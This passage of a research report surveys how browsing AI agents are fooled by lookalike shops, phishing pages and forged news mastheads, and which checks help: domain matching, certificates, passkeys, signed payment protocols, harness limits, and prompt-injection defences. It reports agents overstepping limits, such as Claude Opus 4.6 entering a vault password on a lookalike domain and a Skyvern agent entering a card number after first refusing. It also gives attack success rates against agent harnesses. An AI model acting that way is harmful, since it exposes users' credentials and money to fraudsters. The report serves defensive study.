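The researchers also sorted some of the phishing pages by type. TraceScope caught 74% of the 76 that imitated a brand, 56% of the 16 with little or no branding, and all 12 that sought something other than a password, such as access to a cryptocurrency wallet. It caught only 2 of the 12 that hid their content until the visitor completed a step, even though the system's main advantage is that it interacts with pages.

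In the two-week pilot, security analysts submitted suspicious addresses from their daily work. Of the 71 that still worked, 46 were phishing. TraceScope caught 30 of them and wrongly flagged 2 of the 25 benign ones.

| Detector | Recall, Ji and colleagues (2021–2023 pages) | Recall, Ji and Kim (2024 pages) | Recall, Zhang and colleagues (live brand copies) | Recall, Zhang and colleagues (pilot) |
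|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 61–70% | 35–43% | 30% | 7% |
| PhishIntention | 52–53% | 28–32% | 5% | 11% |
| PhishVLM | Not tested | Not tested | 32% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Not tested | 94% | Not tested | Not tested |
| TraceScope | Not tested | Not tested | 74% | 65% |

The ranges show how results change with a longer or updated reference list. The pilot figures for the three older systems include pages that blocked their browser, so part of the gap comes from blocked pages rather than wrong classifications.

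TraceScope's median cost was about $0.24 per address, and its visiting agent could spend up to a minute on each. That is reasonable for a link someone has already reported, but not for every page an agent opens. A browsing agent could do a simpler check itself. When Wu and colleagues directly asked the six models in ScamWorld whether sites were scams, the models recognised 88% to 100% of the scam sites and wrongly flagged up to 9% of the legitimate ones.

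### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can have high recall and a low false-alarm rate, and most of its alarms can still be wrong. Suppose 1 site in 1,000 is fake, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 sites, 100 are fake and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 genuine sites, which is 999. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

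In general, if $\pi$ is the share of sites that are fake, $r$ the recall and $q$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}.$$

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one in 1,050 genuine sites, for half of the alarms to be correct. A test on 100 or 243 genuine sites is far too small to establish a rate that low.

Dalton and colleagues measured this effect on real pages. They set each detector to catch 90% of the phishing pages and varied how common those pages were. The detectors classified each page by its address and HTML, without a reference list.

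| Share of pages that were phishing | Precision of a small language model trained for the task | Precision of Gemini 2.5 Pro without such training |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 97% | 94% |
| 5% | 86% | 79% |
| 1% | 54% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 7% |

Dalton and colleagues attribute most of the strong results in earlier research to test sets with unrealistically many phishing pages. When they cleaned two older public datasets, they also removed 66% of the supposed phishing pages from one and 44% from the other. Many of these were error messages left after the original site had gone, so a detector trained on such data could learn to recognise missing pages instead of counterfeit ones.

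TraceScope's published scores imply about 12 false alarms among the 467 benign addresses, or 2.6%. At that rate, if only 1 address in 1,000 were phishing, about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend it for links that have already aroused suspicion, not as a first filter.

If TraceScope were used in that way on the 1,094 sites flagged in the example above, and kept its published recall and false-alarm rate, it would still flag about 74 of the fake sites and 26 of the genuine ones. Precision would rise from 9% to about 74%, while overall recall would fall from 95% to 74%. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. They probably share some, since both could misclassify an unusual but genuine login page.

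The share of fake sites also depends on what the agent is doing. It is presumably much higher among links in unexpected emails than among shops the user has bought from before, so the same alarm deserves more weight when the link came from such an email.

### Counterfeit news sites

Phishing detectors can miss a counterfeit newspaper because they look for credential theft. Li and colleagues define a phishing page as one that presents itself as a known brand and collects credentials in some way. A false article under a copied masthead meets only the first condition. PhishIntention would not flag the page because it has no login form, and the operator of a phishing blocklist might see no reason to add it.

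The central rule still applies, since a newspaper's masthead on a domain the newspaper does not own is suspicious even if the page asks for nothing. But the detector needs a reference list of publishers. Li and colleagues sorted phishing targets into ten main industries, including finance, telecommunications and postal services, none of them news. A list that covers the usual targets of password theft may leave out many of the newspapers that Doppelganger copied.

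Innocent mismatches are also common in news. Newspapers republish agency reports, broadcasters post clips on social networks, and some publishers run mirror sites on other domains for readers in countries that block the main one. A detector would have to distinguish a page presented as the newspaper's own site from one that only credits the newspaper for an article.

Domain comparison works well against some of these campaigns. A program that watched for publishers' names under every domain ending could have found many of Doppelganger's domains without measuring similarity. But it would have to keep checking domains after registration. The operators registered the domains for the October 2026 wave 17 months in advance, and an analyst who inspected them then might have found nothing to report.

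A detector would need the exact links to counterfeit news pages, because both Doppelganger and Endless Mayfly redirected many visitors without those links to the real publisher. None of the detector studies reports a recall or false-alarm rate for counterfeit news sites.

Reading a false article does no harm until the agent repeats it, so the agent has time, which it lacks at a checkout, to compare the domain with the publisher's before answering. A false alarm also does less harm than one that stops a purchase, because the agent can look for the story on the publisher's own site or tell the user which domain it came from.

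## Which signs of identity can an agent verify?

Besides using a detector to estimate whether a page is fake, an agent can look for evidence that it is genuine. An impostor cannot copy some of this evidence the way it can copy a logo. Most of the evidence ties the page to a domain, so the agent still has to know which domain belongs to which organisation.

### The domain that the browser reports

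The browser records which host it contacted, so a harness can read the current address from the browser and extract the registrable domain. Nothing the page displays can change that address.

The harness needs to read the page's address again just before the agent types or pays, because the address can change after a link opens. The advertisement for the counterfeit ALDI shop redirected visitors to a second domain, so an address recorded when the link opened would have been out of date by the checkout.

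The address bar shows only the main page's address. Many legitimate shops embed a card form from their payment provider's domain, and a form can send its contents to yet another domain. An agent can get these addresses from the browser but not from a screenshot, and an unfamiliar domain among them is often legitimate.

### What a certificate proves

When a browser opens an https address, the site presents a certificate. The certificate's issuer, called a certificate authority, vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain. The browser checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate, that the certificate has not expired and that it covers the host in the address. The server must also prove that it holds the matching private key.

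Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority has to confirm that the applicant controls the domain. It might ask the applicant to publish a code on the site or answer an email. Mozilla's *Non-Standard Email Address Prefixes for Domain Ownership Validation* explains that industry rules restrict which addresses an authority may use for the email check.

For most certificates, the certificate authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. Someone who registers `harbourbank-accounts.example` to imitate the fictional Harbour Bank does control that domain, so the authority can correctly issue a certificate and the browser can correctly accept it. Neither step requires anyone to check whether the owner is honest or may use the bank's name.

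Some certificates identify an organisation. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on, give domain-validated and organisation-validated certificates different codes, so a program can tell them apart. Under these requirements, the authority checks an applicant for an organisation-validated certificate against official records or a reliable database, then contacts the organisation to confirm that the requester works for it.

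Some certificates include the organisation's legal name, which a harness can read even though browsers no longer display it beside the address. The legal name may look nothing like the brand, and companies in different places can have the same one. Many genuine sites have only a basic certificate without a name, so a missing name is not a warning sign.

### Logins that work only on the right site

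An origin-bound credential is a login secret that software releases only to the site for which the user created it. Its advantage over the domain and the certificate is that the agent does not need to find out which domain belongs to the bank. The login is already tied to the right domain if the user set it up on the bank's genuine site.

#### Password managers

A password manager stores the site's address with each saved password. On a later visit, it gets the page's address from the browser and compares the two. Some managers require the same host, while others accept any host under the same registrable domain. The manager offers to fill in the password only if the addresses match, so it would offer nothing on `harbourbank-accounts.example`, even if the page looked exactly like the bank's.

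A password manager can confirm only that a site's domain matches one saved on an earlier visit. It cannot help with a site where the user has no account, and if the user first saved a password on a counterfeit site, it would fill in that password there again.

#### Passkeys

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The current standard is *Web Authentication* (2026), published by W3C, which sets many of the web's technical standards. When a customer registers with Harbour Bank, an authenticator, which can be a phone, a security key or software on a computer, creates the pair. It stores the private key with the bank's identifier, `harbourbank.example`, and the bank receives only the public key. A later login has four steps.

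1. The bank's server sends a challenge, a random value that it has not used before.
2. The browser checks that the page may use the requested identifier, then passes the identifier and the page's origin to the authenticator.
3. The authenticator looks for a private key with that identifier, asks the user to approve with a touch, fingerprint or PIN, and signs a response.
4. The bank checks the signature with the public key it stored, and checks that the response contains its own challenge and origin.

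The signature has the form

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(a \,\Vert\, H(c)\big),$$

where $k$ is the private key and $H$ is a hash function. The data $a$ include a hash of the site's identifier and a record of the user's approval, and $c$ contains the challenge and the page's full origin. The symbol $\Vert$ means that the authenticator joins the two pieces of data before signing.

In the second step, the identifier must be the page's own host or a parent domain that still includes the registrable domain. In W3C's example, a page at `https://login.example.com:1337` may use `login.example.com` or `example.com`. It may not use `m.login.example.com`, which is a different host, or `com`, which would cover millions of unrelated sites.

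Suppose the page is a copy at `harbourbank-accounts.example`. If it requests a login under its own identifier, the authenticator has no key for it. If it requests one under the bank's identifier, the browser blocks the request because that identifier is neither the copy's host nor a parent domain of that host. Neither request reveals whether the user has a passkey for the bank. Even if faulty software produced a signature, the signed data would contain the copy's origin, and the bank would reject it.

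A passkey proves to the bank that the right customer is logging in, but it doesn't prove to the customer that any other request on a page is safe. A counterfeit shop can take a card number without asking for a login, and a dishonest shop can offer real passkeys.

#### How an agent can lose this protection

Anyone who has a password can use it, so its protection depends entirely on the software that decides where to release it. If a harness gives the model the password as text, the model decides where to enter it and may rely on the logo. In 1Password's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained the user's password from the vault and submitted it on a lookalike domain. A password manager that filled in the form itself would have found no login saved for that domain.

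The harness could preserve the protection of that domain match by letting the password manager fill in the login form without showing the model the password. The model could then request a login on any page, but the password manager would enter the credentials only on the right domain.

A model cannot give away a passkey in this way, because the private key never appears on the page or in the model's input. W3C makes authenticators responsible for obtaining the user's consent, so an agent working alone must wait for the user. If a developer used a software authenticator that approved every request automatically, the domain check would still work, but the recorded approval would no longer mean that a person had agreed.

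### Signed content and publishers' own lists

A news reader usually has no account with the newspaper, so saved logins cannot identify the newspaper. Publishers can sign their content instead. The main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The publisher's software records where a photo or video came from, adds a hash of the file, signs the record and usually embeds it in the file. To check the file, a program recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, and looks for the signer's certificate authority on a list of trusted authorities.

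The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), an industry standards body, maintains such a list for news. IPTC's *Media Provenance* describes how publishers apply and prove their identity before a certificate authority issues the certificate. Applicants must give IPTC the name of their registered legal entity. IPTC says it vouches only for a publisher's identity, not for the truth of what the publisher produces.

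Adoption is still limited. IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* names the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcaster WDR and the news agency AFP among the publishers involved. IPTC is still trying to get most checking software to accept its certificates. *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025), also from IPTC, presents the IPTC list as an addition to the general C2PA list. A program that uses only the general list might therefore report that a BBC video was signed by an unrecognised signer.

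An agent that works from screenshots can't see content credentials, because they are stored in the file and don't appear on the screen. A signature on a photo also doesn't cover the article around it, so a genuine AFP photo keeps its valid signature wherever someone republishes it. The copied news sites of October 2026 carried forged AFP bylines, which are ordinary text with no signature to check. Most genuine news still has no credentials, so their absence is weak evidence of forgery.

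Publishers can also list the sites and social media accounts they control. One format for this is trust.txt, a plain text file that a publisher places on its main site. Each listed site can publish a file that names the publisher in return, so software can check the connection in both directions. Such a list could have helped with the false Euronews clips, where the only domain available to check was the social network's. The list is the publisher's own claim, so the agent must fetch it from a domain it already knows is the publisher's. An account missing from the list may be fake, or the publisher may have forgotten to add it.

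### Checking an article under a newspaper's masthead

Suppose a user asks for news about a flood, and the agent finds an article under the masthead of the Daily Lantern, an invented newspaper. The browser shows the domain as `lanternreports.example`, which the agent doesn't recognise.

The agent needs the newspaper's real domain from a source other than the article, because whoever built the page chose its links and its "About us" text. A maintained reference list or the user's bookmarks would work. The model's memory is a weaker source, as Netcraft's test showed. In this example, the reference list gives the domain as `dailylantern.example`.

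The agent opens that address directly, confirms in the browser that it has not landed on another domain, and searches the site for the article. If the text matches, it can cite the newspaper's page and ignore the other one. If the wording differs, it should use the newspaper's version and might warn the user about the altered copy.

A failed search is harder to interpret, because the newspaper may have deleted the article or may run a second site that the reference list lacks. The agent can check whether `dailylantern.example` links to `lanternreports.example` or lists it as one of the newspaper's sites. A link in the other direction would not be evidence that the newspaper runs both sites, since anyone can link to a newspaper.

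If the agent finds no connection, it can tell the user that a page at `lanternreports.example` uses the Daily Lantern's name and that it could not find the article on the newspaper's own site. This is accurate whether the page is a forgery or the newspaper's neglected side project. The agent would be wrong to report that the Daily Lantern had published the story.

The agent should also record the address where it read the article, in case the site's operator later redirects the link to the real publisher, as Endless Mayfly's operators did. It should check other articles that repeat the story in the same way before counting them as confirmation. A successful check would establish only who published the article, not that the story is true, since Reuters itself published the false World Cup story.

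### Do payment protocols identify the merchant?

Companies are developing protocols that let agents buy from shops through structured messages instead of clicking through web pages. An agent using such a protocol could in principle learn exactly who would receive the money, but the designers have worked mostly on how a shop or bank can trust the agent.

#### AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) appeared in September 2025, and further standardisation is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, existing payment systems are designed for a person to click "buy" on a trusted website. The documentation raises three questions about purchases made by agents: how to verify that the user authorised the purchase, whether the request matches what the user wanted, and who is accountable if something goes wrong.

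AP2 uses two signed records called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. If the user is present, the shop signs the final checkout, and the user approves it on a screen that no language model controls. If the user will be away, they sign limits in advance, such as a budget or a list of permitted merchants, and the agent later signs a purchase within those limits. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker.

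AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out what each participant must verify. The merchant checks the purchase mandate, the provider of the user's payment details checks the payment mandate, and the merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout. None of these rules requires anyone to confirm that the merchant owns the brand it uses.

The list of permitted merchants could stop a payment to an impostor, depending on who checks it. The merchant itself checks the limits in the purchase mandate, so they offer little protection against a dishonest merchant. The payment mandate can also restrict who receives the money, and the provider of the payment details checks that restriction independently.

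The merchant's entry in such a list must include an identifier and a name, but a website is optional. In one of AP2's sample approval requests, the data for the user's screen include the merchant's name, the product and the price, but no web address. A user who saw only that screen would be judging the shop by its name, as they might on a counterfeit site.

#### UCP

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers the rest of the shopping process and can use AP2 for the payment. A merchant publishes its signing keys in a profile at a fixed address on its own domain, over HTTPS and without redirects. When a signature is valid, UCP identifies the signer by the web address that supplied the key.

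UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* uses these keys to protect the checkout. The merchant signs the items, prices and other terms. The agent's platform must fetch the key from the merchant's profile and verify the signature before showing the checkout to the user. The extension is optional, but once both sides agree to use it, neither can return to an unsigned checkout.

UCP authenticates the merchant only as the holder of a domain. The signature shows that nobody altered the terms in transit, and a stranger could not sign for ALDI's real domain. But if the counterfeit ALDI shop had supported UCP, its signature for its own `.shop` domain would also have been valid. The agent would still have had to compare that domain with ALDI's.

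A valid signature may still lead the agent to an unfamiliar domain. Shopify puts the profiles of the shops it hosts under `myshopify.com`, so the agent could be led to a Shopify address when the brand is known by its own domain.

#### Approval by a company

With no technical check on brand ownership, companies decide which merchants to admit. PayPal says AP2's trust model currently relies on signed mandates and "curated allow-lists of trusted participants", and that checks based on HTTPS and domain ownership will follow. Google still requires merchants that use UCP to keep complete business contact details in its Merchant Center.

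OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* describes a similar arrangement for ChatGPT. Only approved partners can supply product listings, and OpenAI can ban sellers. For purchases inside ChatGPT, the merchant receives a payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry date, and the merchant's payment provider processes the transaction. The token limits how much a bad merchant could take, while OpenAI's approval and the merchant's contract with its payment provider are the evidence of who the merchant is. More recently, *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift*, from the payment company Checkout.com, reports a move to checkouts that merchants control. An agent that has to finish the purchase on the merchant's own site also needs to check the domain there.

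IETF's *AGTP-MERCHANT* (2026) proposes a more direct solution, in which merchants would register their identities the same way agents do, and the agent would verify the merchant immediately before each purchase. A failed check would produce a "Counterparty Unverified" response. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal for discussion, so agents cannot yet rely on shops to support it.

These checks apply only when the agent buys through the protocol. A counterfeit shop with an ordinary web checkout can ignore them, and so can an agent that buys by clicking through the shop's pages.

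### Where valid signs are not enough

The verifiable signs work best when a site imitates a brand whose domain the agent already knows. Otherwise, they can raise a false alarm or give no warning.

| What the agent checks | Copy of a known brand | Genuine company's new domain | Hacked genuine site | Dishonest seller under its own name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain against a list of brands' domains | Mismatch | Mismatch until someone updates the list | Match | Usually no entry to compare |
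| Saved password or passkey | No login offered | Usually no login offered | Login works | No saved login for a new customer |
| Merchant's signature under UCP | Valid for the copy's domain | Valid for the new domain | Valid if the attacker can use the merchant's key | Valid |

An agent that doesn't know a brand has nothing to compare its site with. A small genuine shop and a fraudster's invented shop can both have a matching domain, a valid certificate and a correctly signed checkout. In ScamWorld, invented brands deceived agents more often than copies of real brands did.

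Companies can reduce false alarms about new domains by linking them to old ones. The latest passkey standard lets one passkey work on several domains of the same company, and PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026) reports that browsers have supported this since 2024. The company lists the domains in a file at a fixed address on its site, according to guptadeepak's *WebAuthn Level 3* (2026). If an agent found a new domain listed in the file on a domain it already knew, it would have good evidence that the company claimed the new one. But a company that doesn't use passkeys has no reason to publish the file, so a missing file is only weak evidence that a new domain is fake.

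When attackers break into a genuine site, the domain and certificate remain correct, and a passkey login succeeds on a page the attackers control. They do not obtain the passkey's private key, but they may still be able to misuse the account once the user has logged in. Shops face a similar problem when their signing keys are stolen. UCP's *Message Signatures* warns that a compromised key remains valid until the merchant removes it from its profile, and recommends replacing keys every 90 days. Detection therefore depends on the merchant or on something suspicious in the request itself.

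A dishonest seller can pass every identity check under its real name, take the money and send nothing. Verification still helps the buyer afterwards. The signed records from AP2 can serve as evidence in a dispute about what the user approved and what the merchant offered, and a payment provider that has a contract with the seller knows whom to pursue.

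## What limits on the agent reduce the harm?

A password manager leaves a login form empty if it has no login saved for the page's domain, regardless of how the model classifies the page. Developers can similarly restrict an agent's other actions. These limits matter because no detector finds every counterfeit site, and agents sometimes continue even after flagging a site as suspicious.

How much a limit helps depends on the harm. One agent might be about to buy the television from the counterfeit ALDI shop, while another might be reading a forged story under the Daily Lantern's masthead at `lanternreports.example`.

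### Why a check outside the model works

A model can only propose an action, and the harness carries it out, so a program in the harness can block it. For example, the program could send card details only to domains that the user has approved. Even if the model classifies the `.shop` site as ALDI's with high confidence, the program does not submit the form, because the domain is not on the approved list. The copied logo cannot affect this decision because the program does not use it as input.

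OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker will believe some customers who lie, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can give away.

Many harnesses have no such check. In *Harness Matters*, Wu and colleagues tested six open-source harnesses with seven models and identified the stage where each failed attack stopped. The last stage of a harness turns the model's plan into clicks and typing. At that stage, four harnesses stopped none of the web-page attacks that reached it, and the other two stopped 1.6% and 4.1%. The four that stopped none used fixed rules that only translated the plan into browser commands and didn't check whether an action was safe.

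In one run, an agent on the Skyvern 1.0 harness had to complete a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. Its instructions told it not to provide sensitive information, and at first it refused. But it didn't notice that the form had been submitted, so it kept filling it in again. On later attempts it reasoned that the card field was irrelevant, then that it was necessary, and entered the number. A program that blocked card numbers in job applications would have blocked it on every attempt.

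The same model can be much safer in one harness than in another. With GPT-4o, Agent-E resisted 84% of the attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 43%, not counting attacks that failed because the agent lacked the skill to carry them out. Across all the models, however, Agent-E was able to complete 61% of the tasks, compared with 85% for Skyvern 2.0.

Deceptive pages also succeeded in 22% of tests on Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and 26% on Google's Gemini Computer Use. The pages used features such as pop-ups, extra form fields and preselected options. These results are evidence that agents need limits, but because the pages did not include lookalike domains, the results do not show how well a particular limit would stop a counterfeit shop.

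### Measures against prompt injection

Vendors have built many of their limits on agents to stop prompt injection. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls it the primary new threat to browsers with agents. These limits mostly guard against pages that divert the agent from the user's request or steal data without the user noticing, and a counterfeit shop may do neither.

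A web address can carry stolen data in its query. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that lets an agent open an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. An address containing one user's private data is unlikely to pass.

Another measure applies to the agent the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops a script on one site from reading another site's content. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that existing agents frequently carry data from one site to another, even when nobody is attacking them. The paper's software, SOPGuard, enforces the policy and slows the browser only slightly.

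| Measure | What it does | Likely result at the counterfeit ALDI shop |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | A second model, which sees a description of each proposed action but not the page, rejects actions that do not serve the user's goal | Approval, because buying the television serves the goal |
| Chrome's injection classifier | A program scans each page for content that targets the model | No alarm at an ordinary checkout |
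| OpenAI's address check | The agent opens only public addresses automatically | The page opens if the crawler has found it |
| SOPGuard | Software blocks unauthorised movement of data between sites | Little effect on card details that the user supplied directly |

OpenAI acknowledges that its address check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy. The check might delay a visit to a page that went online an hour ago, whether the page is counterfeit or genuine.

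OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* gives another rule, that instructions from a website cannot authorise ChatGPT to share information. The fake ALDI shop would not need to give such an instruction, because the user had already told the agent to buy.

Keeping an agent to the user's request helps when a page contains instructions to do something extra. In a further test, Wu and colleagues gave Agent-E's planner the user's original words as well as a summary from another part of the system. The share of remaining attacks that stopped at the planning stage rose from 19% to 44%.

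### Limiting the task to approved sites

If the agent could visit only ALDI's own domain, it would never reach the `.shop` site. A list of approved publishers would also keep it off `lanternreports.example`, provided the limit covers reading as well as clicking and typing. An approved list is one of the few limits that work against both the purchase and the false story. But someone looking for a cheap television probably wants the agent to try shops they have never heard of, which a strict list would block.

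OpenAI raises two more objections to lists of trusted sites. A link can start on a trusted domain and redirect to another, so checking only the first address is not enough. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which can train people to click through without thinking.

Chrome's designers tried to avoid a fixed list by limiting the agent to sites chosen for each task. Parker describes one set of sites that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. A separate component, which does not receive untrusted page content, decides whether a site is relevant to the task. It also checks the new address if a page redirects the browser. The first release used only the second set.

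A site's relevance to the task is weak evidence of who runs it. A shop that sells televisions is relevant to a request for a television, whoever runs it, and a forged story about a flood is relevant to a question about the flood. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, add that it is unclear how Chrome judges relevance or how well that judgement withstands malicious input. The relevance limit could still stop an agent at the false shop from also acting in the user's webmail.

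Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to review a plan before the task starts. It also says that Gemini, the model behind the agent, will choose the sites and may share personal information with them. Users who approve the plan may therefore not yet know which sites will receive their data.

OpenAI gives the user more control over individual sites. ChatGPT can carry out web tasks in a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it asks the user by default before opening each new website. The question would come before the false ALDI purchase, but it would help only if the user noticed the unfamiliar domain. Users who tire of the questions can let ChatGPT review addresses and ask only about those that seem unsafe, but they then rely on a model to recognize unsafe sites.

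Vendors also restrict agents' access to sensitive sites. Chrome checks addresses against a list and asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome entirely from sensitive sites such as banks. These measures protect the user's real accounts but prevent some legitimate tasks. They protect less against lookalike sites, because a list of real banks would not include a fake one on a new domain.

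### Keeping secrets from the model

An agent cannot give away a password it does not have. Google's password manager signs in to sites for the agent without sharing the password with Gemini. In OpenAI's cloud browser, the user types the password into a separate form, which sends it to the remote browser without showing it to the model.

OpenAI's form hides the password from the model but could still deliver it to a counterfeit bank page open in the remote browser. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to check the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The user can also inspect the address, a preview of the form and the live page. A saved password tied to the bank's domain would be a stronger check, but the cloud browser does not use the passwords saved in the user's own browser.

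The browser also has to stop the model from reading a password once it is in the form. In tests in January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude for Chrome and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser could read passwords that the page displayed as dots. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026, so the Atlas result is now mainly of historical interest.

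The false ALDI shop needs a card number and a delivery address, not a password. Withholding the card number would stop the payment. The address is harder to withhold, because a shop may need it to calculate the delivery charge before the user decides whether to buy. Withholding private information makes no difference to the forged Daily Lantern story, which doesn't need any from the user.

### Checking the destination before data leaves

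A destination check runs just before the agent submits something and tests whether the recipient is the right one. OpenAI's phishing review does this for logins, but OpenAI does not publish how often the review misses counterfeit pages or rejects genuine ones. The consumer technology site Techlicious reports that Google says Chrome checks whether sites are legitimate and uses both Safe Browsing, which often misses new sites, and scam detection on the user's device.

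#### SUPERVISOR

*When Bots Take the Bait* introduces and measures a broader check, a module called SUPERVISOR. It sits between the agent's reasoning and the browser, runs two consistency checks, and can block an action before it happens.

The environment check compares the page with facts the agent had at the start. If the user's background information gives `hr@example.com` as the address for a job application, the check should reject a page that would send the application to `hrs@example.com`.

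The intention check uses the user's request to determine what the agent may do. It sorts actions into ordinary browsing, risky clicks such as downloads, and entering or submitting data. It also sorts the data into generic text, personal information and highly sensitive details. For example, a user who asks for a summary of product reviews has not authorised the agent to submit a home address, so the check would block that.

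SUPERVISOR reduced the attack success rate by an average of 78.1% in relative terms across the five agent frameworks. The original average was 67.5%, so about 15% of attacks would still succeed. The module increased running time by 7.7% and lowered the share of ordinary web tasks that agents completed from 81.7% to 79.0%. AGrail, an earlier module that also checks permissions, reduced attack success by 63.9% and lowered task completion to 72.4%.

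The choice of language model inside SUPERVISOR made little difference. Across seven models tested on a sample of 100 tasks, between 16.6% and 18.2% of attacks still succeeded. The agent framework mattered more, with an average of 9% of attacks succeeding on SeeAct and 26% on Browser Use.

These results provide little evidence about the ALDI purchase. The researchers counted something as an attack only if the page contradicted the background information or asked for more than the user's goal required. Paying is part of buying a television, so the intention check would allow it. The environment check could flag the purchase only if the background information included something the shop contradicted, such as ALDI's real domain.

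SUPERVISOR can also use outside services to check whether links are safe, which might have filled this gap. The researchers switched that option off because their test pages were on their own computers, so the published reduction comes from the two consistency checks alone.

Both checks also use a language model to interpret the page, so they can make mistakes. The researchers examined 50 attacks that got through and found that the module sometimes missed contradictions on pages with a lot of text. If the user gave only a vague request, such as "complete the form", the module could also conclude that private details were allowed.

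The forged news story would probably pass as well. The agent only has to open and read a page, and SUPERVISOR does not check which newspaper the agent names in its answer.

### Asking the user or handing over the task

Google says its agent aims to ask for confirmation before it submits forms or sends messages. The agent may ask the user to take over to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. These are not guarantees, and Google lists a purchase without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make. It holds the user responsible for such mistakes.

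OpenAI's cloud browser prompts the user in the chat before it makes a payment or confirms a booking. At launch, its tasks stopped if a site required a login or payment, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. That limit would have prevented the ALDI purchase even if nobody recognised the fraud, but it would also have prevented every legitimate purchase.

Perplexity's Comet has had fewer controls of this kind. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, Comet proceeds without approval once a task has started, and Perplexity has published research on prompt injection but no safety evaluation of Comet itself. In some of Guardio's 2025 tests, however, Comet left the checkout to the user.

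At the other extreme, Microsoft's Copilot in the Edge browser could read several open tabs in early 2026, but in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests it could not type on a page or carry out other actions there. So it could not have bought the television, though it could have summarised the forged story. The University of Washington, where the two researchers work, notes that Firefox with its AI Mode was both the least risky browser in the study and the least capable.

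#### What the user sees

Asking the user to confirm an action helps only if the request includes information that could reveal the impostor. If the agent asks "Buy this television from ALDI for A$124.25?", it repeats the impostor's false name, and a user who wants the television will probably agree. If the request also shows the domain, taken from the browser rather than from the model's description, the user has a chance to notice the `.shop` address. OpenAI advised users to check the website and the intended recipient before confirming.

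Handing the checkout over to the user has a similar weakness. The user arrives at a page the agent chose, without having seen the advertisement or redirect that led there, and may assume the agent has already checked the shop. They can see the address bar if the product displays one, but many people rarely look at it.

#### How often the user has to decide

Nearly all requests for approval will be for genuine purchases. Suppose 1 in 100 of the checkouts an agent reaches is fraudulent, and the agent tries to pay at 28% of those, its rate for payment scams in ScamWorld. In 10,000 checkouts, the user would be asked to approve 28 fraudulent payments and up to 9,900 genuine ones, or up to about 350 genuine payments for each fraudulent one.

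People who are asked to confirm many actions may stop reading the requests long before a fraudulent one appears. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which users did not reliably notice warnings and repeated permission prompts led to less secure behaviour. In one of the cited studies, a bank experiment by Schechter and colleagues, about half of the participants ignored the final warning. If users likewise approved half of the fraudulent payments, confirmation would still prevent the other half. That would be a considerable benefit for large payments, but not enough to justify removing the other checks.

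A harness could prompt the user less often by requiring approval only for the first payment to each domain, or for unusually large payments. The weekly groceries would then go through without a prompt, but the first payment to a new `.shop` domain would always need approval. However, a shop that was hacked after being approved would keep its approval.

Constant supervision would avoid some of these problems, but it removes much of the reason to use an agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a discontinued product whose "watch mode" required users to supervise the agent on certain sites. Its replacement, the cloud browser, can keep working after the user closes the computer and pauses when it needs a decision.

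### Limits on what the agent reports

A harness that asks for confirmation only before payments, password entry or form submissions won't stop a false attribution in a chat answer, which involves none of these. OpenAI advises users to check an answer's sources before relying on it.

The most drastic precaution is to stop the agent from reading live pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits or turns off features including live web access. Without live access, an agent can't open a forged news story or read today's real news.

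An agent can also repeat false information from a page after the visit ends. Several of the agents that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested used earlier conversations when answering later questions. The researchers describe a user who visits a counterfeit bank page with a false telephone number. The agent might recognise the page as phishing at the time, but later give the same number when the user asks how to call the bank. This could happen even if the page contained no prompt injection.

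The researchers did not test that example with a phishing page, but they found that Comet combined facts from several test sites about an invented person called Alice, and that ChatGPT sometimes confused which page a fact came from. An agent that read a forged news story could similarly lose track of its address and attribute the claim to the Daily Lantern.

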